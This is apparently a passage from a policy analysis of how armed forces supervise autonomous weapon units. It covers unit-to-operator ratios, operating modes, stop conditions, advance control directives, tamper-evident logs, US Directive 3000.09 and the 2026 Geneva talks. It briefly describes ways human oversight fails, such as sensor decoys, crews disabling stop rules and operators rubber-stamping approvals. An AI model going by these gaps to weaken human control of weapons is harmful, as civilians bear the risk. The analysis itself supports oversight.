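| Choose a mode for each type of target | Software recognises some targets far more reliably than others | In approval mode, some targets escape before anyone answers | Operators approve almost everything within seconds |
| Set a maximum ratio and write down why | Somebody must have time to review targets carefully | More operators, or fewer units in action | Reviews get shorter as the mission goes on |
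| Name who may change the mode or the ratio | A change during the mission can undo the planning | Delay while the operator contacts that person | The log contains a setting that nobody ordered |
| Limit the area, the time and the number of attacks | Conditions change, and a fault can repeat itself | Units return with ammunition while targets remain | Headquarters keeps extending the limits by radio |
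| Define when units must stop | The facts behind the order may no longer be true | An enemy may learn how to make the units stop | Crews switch the rule off because it interrupts them |
| Plan handovers and overload | Units may pass to someone who cannot supervise them | Some operators have spare time on a normal day | Alerts expire while two people each think the other has the unit |

The mode should vary by target because a transmitting radar has a distinctive signal, while a supply lorry looks much like a farm truck. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, suggests that a force could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. That rule would have prohibited any unit in delegated mode from attacking the farm truck. Deveraux warns that allowing attacks only on easily recognised targets, such as tracked vehicles and air defences, would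 make the weapons less useful. He prefers to forbid particular actions and let commanders judge the rest.

Suppose a commander has twenty units and two operators, with the same review times as in the farm truck case. Ten units would take up 75% of an operator's time and nine would take up 67.5%, so the commander might launch eighteen and keep two back. But if one control station failed and its units passed to the other operator, that operator's load would rise to 135%. With four units each, the load after the same failure would be 60%. A commander who wants every unit to keep fighting after a failure therefore has to set the ratio of units to operators at about half of what one operator can manage on a normal day. If the ratio is higher, the units from the failed station should hold their fire and return.

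Operators should be able to make the mission safer on their own authority, for example by sending units home or switching from veto to approval mode. Only the commander, or a named deputy, should be able to raise the ratio of units to operators or switch to a less restrictive mode. Deveraux would let divisions or joint task forces authorise autonomous weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions authorise less controversial ones. He argues that if only the most senior officials could approve their use, these weapons would become strategic rather than tactical, and units would rarely get permission to use them.

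Limiting the number of attacks helps contain faults that repeat. If the software labels every bus with a roof rack as a rocket launcher, requiring someone to check the results after five attacks stops the fault after five at most. The time limit should depend on how quickly the area changes, since the share of proposed targets that are wrong can rise sharply when military vehicles leave. An order based on yesterday's traffic should expire unless someone has checked the road again.

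Stop conditions should include a lost link, an overload warning and a suspected wrongful strike. Stopping can endanger soldiers who depend on the units for protection, so the order should specify who will cover those soldiers. During a handover, the first operator should state which unit is being transferred, its target, any approval still in force and what would cancel it. The unit should hold its fire until the second operator accepts. This takes time, but the second operator would then know to call off an attack on a parked lorry if a bus stopped beside it.

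### Devitt's advance control directives

Several writers have proposed ways to record such decisions. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. It would record what a commander authorises autonomous systems to do when people cannot intervene. Devitt intends it for systems that act too fast for people, systems so slow that people stop paying attention, and groups of systems too large to follow in real time.

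The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, operations staff and experts in simulation and decision-making. In simulation, they would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones so that people could examine each decision. They would break a swarm's behaviour into parts that a person can understand. A senior commander would have to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility, but would not need to know every detail.

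Devitt lists nine kinds of content:

- the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities
- the conditions in which it can operate
- the missions and parameters that the commander authorises
- legal obligations
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for functions the manufacturer designed and for behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- what to do with damaged machines
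- the records that the system must keep

The list has no separate entry for the ratio of units to soldiers, which belongs among the mission parameters, along with the evidence supporting it. Listing the manufacturer's functions separately from the commander's choices is especially useful, because it could reveal before a strike that each thinks the other chose the identification threshold.

Devitt also argues that a directive's validity depends on the information given to the commander who signs it. A patient's consent may be invalid if doctors withheld important facts, and a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible for signing. If testers found that one operator could supervise at most four units, and headquarters removed that finding before the commander approved twenty per operator, the signature should not protect headquarters from responsibility.

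The medical comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which Devitt acknowledges. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every choice. War is at least as unpredictable. And unlike patients, who accept risks to themselves, a commander accepts risks mainly on behalf of other people, including civilians who have not agreed to them.

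Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will not depart from the agreement. This makes the machine easier to predict, but it is a disadvantage if a school bus arrives on a road that was empty when the commander signed the directive. A directive for armed units therefore needs an expiry time and stop conditions, and it should not authorise an attack merely because nobody foresaw a reason to forbid it.

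### Deveraux's framework

Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, argues that human control should be judged by earlier decisions as well as by what an operator can do in the last moments of a strike. People design the weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it. His framework has four parts: certification of the people who plan and operate the weapons, authority to use them, restrictions on their use, and accountability when something goes wrong.

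Operators would earn a special qualification through classroom work and simulated missions. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. After an accident, investigators with technical knowledge would examine the whole mission and could add their findings to a shared database, like the one the American armed forces keep for aviation safety.

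In one of Deveraux's imagined missions, small drones protect soldiers by crashing into enemy drones. The operator supervises them on a tablet, but the commander may release the operator from supervising if the enemy is about to overrun the position. This planned change from veto mode to delegated mode is reasonable if the drones can attack only other drones in a small area, but it would be much harder to justify if they could attack vehicles on a nearby road.

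Deveraux is right that much of the important judgement comes before launch. However, he wants to define the "loop" of human involvement so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. A hundred units attacking unreviewed targets would count as under control because people had planned the mission, so the definition would not distinguish a well-supervised mission from a badly supervised one. His checklist is more useful, and it should include the number of units each certified operator may supervise.

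### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype computer program that asks a named person to accept responsibility before launch. The operator goes through five steps:

1. Enter a name, military number and date of last training, which the program checks.
2. Choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
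3. Read and accept, one at a time, the mission's obligations, meaning the conditions under which the robot must use lethal force.
4. Read and accept any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. Type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The program also shows the operator similar past cases. In the proposed design, two authorised people would have to confirm any order to fire against the robot's ethical restrictions, and the system would report the order to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator could immediately stop the robot from firing, without first giving a reason. Commanders could apply the same principle to the operating mode and the ratio of units to operators by making it harder to loosen a safeguard than to stop an attack.

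Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the program displayed the right information, not whether its warnings would change anyone's decisions. One of the researchers posed as a new user and tried two missions based on real events. In one mission, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the program correctly warned that the operator must not fire near cultural property.

A typed name is good evidence that someone saw the conditions, but weaker evidence that they understood them. After dozens of missions, an operator may click through the screens without reading them. Devitt similarly worries that ethical decisions could become a box-ticking exercise. Accepting responsibility for twenty units also does not give an operator time to review all their targets.

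Assigning responsibility before a mission would be fairer if each person signed for what they controlled. The commander would accept responsibility for the number of units per operator, the units' operating mode and the reasons for both choices. The operator would accept a duty to review targets and report overload. The sign-off screen should show the expected review load and let the operator decline the mission. A refusal should go to someone other than the commander who assigned the units.

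### What a log can prove

None of these arrangements will help an investigator much without a reliable log. For every unit, it should record:

- the original images and sensor readings, with the software's category, confidence and main alternative
- the software version, the threshold and the mode, with the name of whoever last changed each setting
- the operator supervising the unit, and when that person accepted it
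- every alert, when it appeared and what else was on the screen
- every approval, veto and lapsed request, and when each command reached the unit
- the order in force, including the maximum ratio and the reasons for it

The clocks used for the mission records must agree, since a two-second error could make a timely stop command look late. The system should send copies of the records away from the unit during the mission where it can, although radio transmissions can reveal the unit's location. Deveraux notes that some autonomous strikes may happen without anyone knowing, so the force also needs to send someone, or another aircraft, to look at the results.

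A system can make tampering easy to detect by adding to each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous one. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later codes, and a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere would expose the change.

An unaltered log can still contain false information. In Devitt's example, a ground robot's software identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, when the enemy has set up cardboard wheels to deceive its sensor. The log correctly records "truck, 95%", and the codes prove only that nobody changed the entry. The 95% describes how well the image fits what the software learned in training, and in fog or against a deliberate deception it may be a poor guide to what is actually there.

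An investigator needs evidence from outside the system, such as wreckage, witnesses, hospital records or satellite pictures. Another unit's log is less useful if that unit has the same camera and software. If intelligence officers had warned about decoys that week, the commander should have required confirmation from a second type of sensor before any attack.

### What the American directive requires

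The law of war and any national weapons review apply however many units one soldier supervises. In the United States, the main additional rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not limit how many units one soldier may supervise.

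According to the Department of Defense's summary of its directive, designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people must use the weapons with "appropriate care". Weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. Deveraux points out that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the directive and gives commanders no guidance on what to do. Realistic testing should include the ratio of units to supervisors that the force intends to use, but officials must infer this because the directive does not state it.

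Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the directive sets broad policies and a process by which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy. It does not require a human to approve each attack, or even to be able to stop it, and Work calls the opposite view a misreading. One operator supervising a hundred units in delegated mode therefore does not automatically violate the directive.

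The 2023 version may no longer be in force. It was the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The deadline fell in early September, and there is no clear public confirmation that the Pentagon met it. A legal adviser should check for a newer or unpublished version before relying on the 2023 text.

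According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum asks for an update to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The officials planning the new Autonomous Warfare Command may also issue guidance. Vincent reports that they were due to send the armed forces implementation guidance and instructions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. Either the update or the implementation guidance could sensibly require a tested ratio, but neither has to.

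ETO AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a law requiring the defense secretary to tell congressional committees within 30 days about any waiver of the directive or a successor directive, and to explain the reasons. But if the rules don't limit how many units one soldier may supervise, a commander can assign too many without a waiver, and Congress may never hear of it.

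### The ICRC's limits and the Geneva talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also recommended that people supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

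These limits would probably have ruled out the delegated attack on the farm truck, because families used the road. They also imply a maximum number of units per operator, although they do not state one, because an operator who cannot look at a unit before it attacks cannot intervene in time.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 its expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. In its 2023 report, which Deveraux quotes, the group asked states to train operators and to limit the types of target and "the duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". Working drafts from 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, again without setting a ratio of units to supervisors. In September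 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down.

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. They and others argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. Jurist reported that the United States preferred voluntary standards and that Russia argued existing law already covers these weapons.

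Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had been deleted.

The conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Any state can still block a binding text. In the meantime, armed forces that are assigning more unmanned units to each soldier will have to set their own limits.

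### A fixed cap or a case-by-case standard

A fixed cap on units per operator is easy to understand and enforce. An operator can point to it when refusing more units, and software can block assignments that exceed it. After a wrongful strike, an investigator can quickly establish whether the commander exceeded the cap. The cap also defines a duty, which makes a charge of dereliction easier to prove.

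Work uses the American CBU-105 bomb to illustrate the drawbacks of strict supervision. The bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds. If a human had to approve or stop each munition, Work argues, a single bomb would require 40 operators. Commanders might use unguided weapons instead and kill more civilians. Work would therefore require a deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack and let the circumstances determine how much supervision should follow.

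The example is persuasive for munitions that people release over a group of targets they have just selected. It is less persuasive for twenty units that search farmland for hours, because the operator may have approved the mission before any of the targets appeared. A search that long also leaves enough time for people to make further decisions.

A fixed limit on units per operator works poorly mainly because the workload varies so much. Suppose a force wants target reviews to take up at most 70% of an operator's time, and each review takes 90 seconds. If each unit at sea finds a possible target every two hours, one operator could supervise 56 units. If each unit in a busy town finds one every five minutes, the operator could supervise only two. A limit of nine would use more operators than necessary at sea and dangerously overload those in the town.

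In both places, however, the operator could carry out at most 28 reviews an hour. A cap on hourly reviews is therefore better than a cap on units alone. The force should set the cap below 28 if operators have other work or difficult targets take longer to review. Once an operator reaches the cap, further requests should lapse or go to someone else. Delegated mode needs a separate limit on attacks, because a force could otherwise stay under the cap by removing reviews.

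A case-by-case standard can account for all these differences, and it fits the legal duty to take feasible precautions. But commanders under pressure will often find a reason to add one more unit. After a death, investigators would have to argue about what the commander should have concluded, and they would have little to compare the commander's judgment with.

The best arrangement is a default cap on the number of units one soldier may supervise, set by testing for each operating mode and type of area, with exceptions that a named senior officer approves in writing. An exception might cover ships facing a mass missile attack in airspace clear of civilian aircraft, and it should expire when the attack ends. A commander who exceeds the cap without an approved exception should have to explain why in any disciplinary inquiry, but the prosecution must still prove guilt in a criminal court. Staying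 within the cap should not excuse a commander who knew that the operator was exhausted or that the road was full of civilians.
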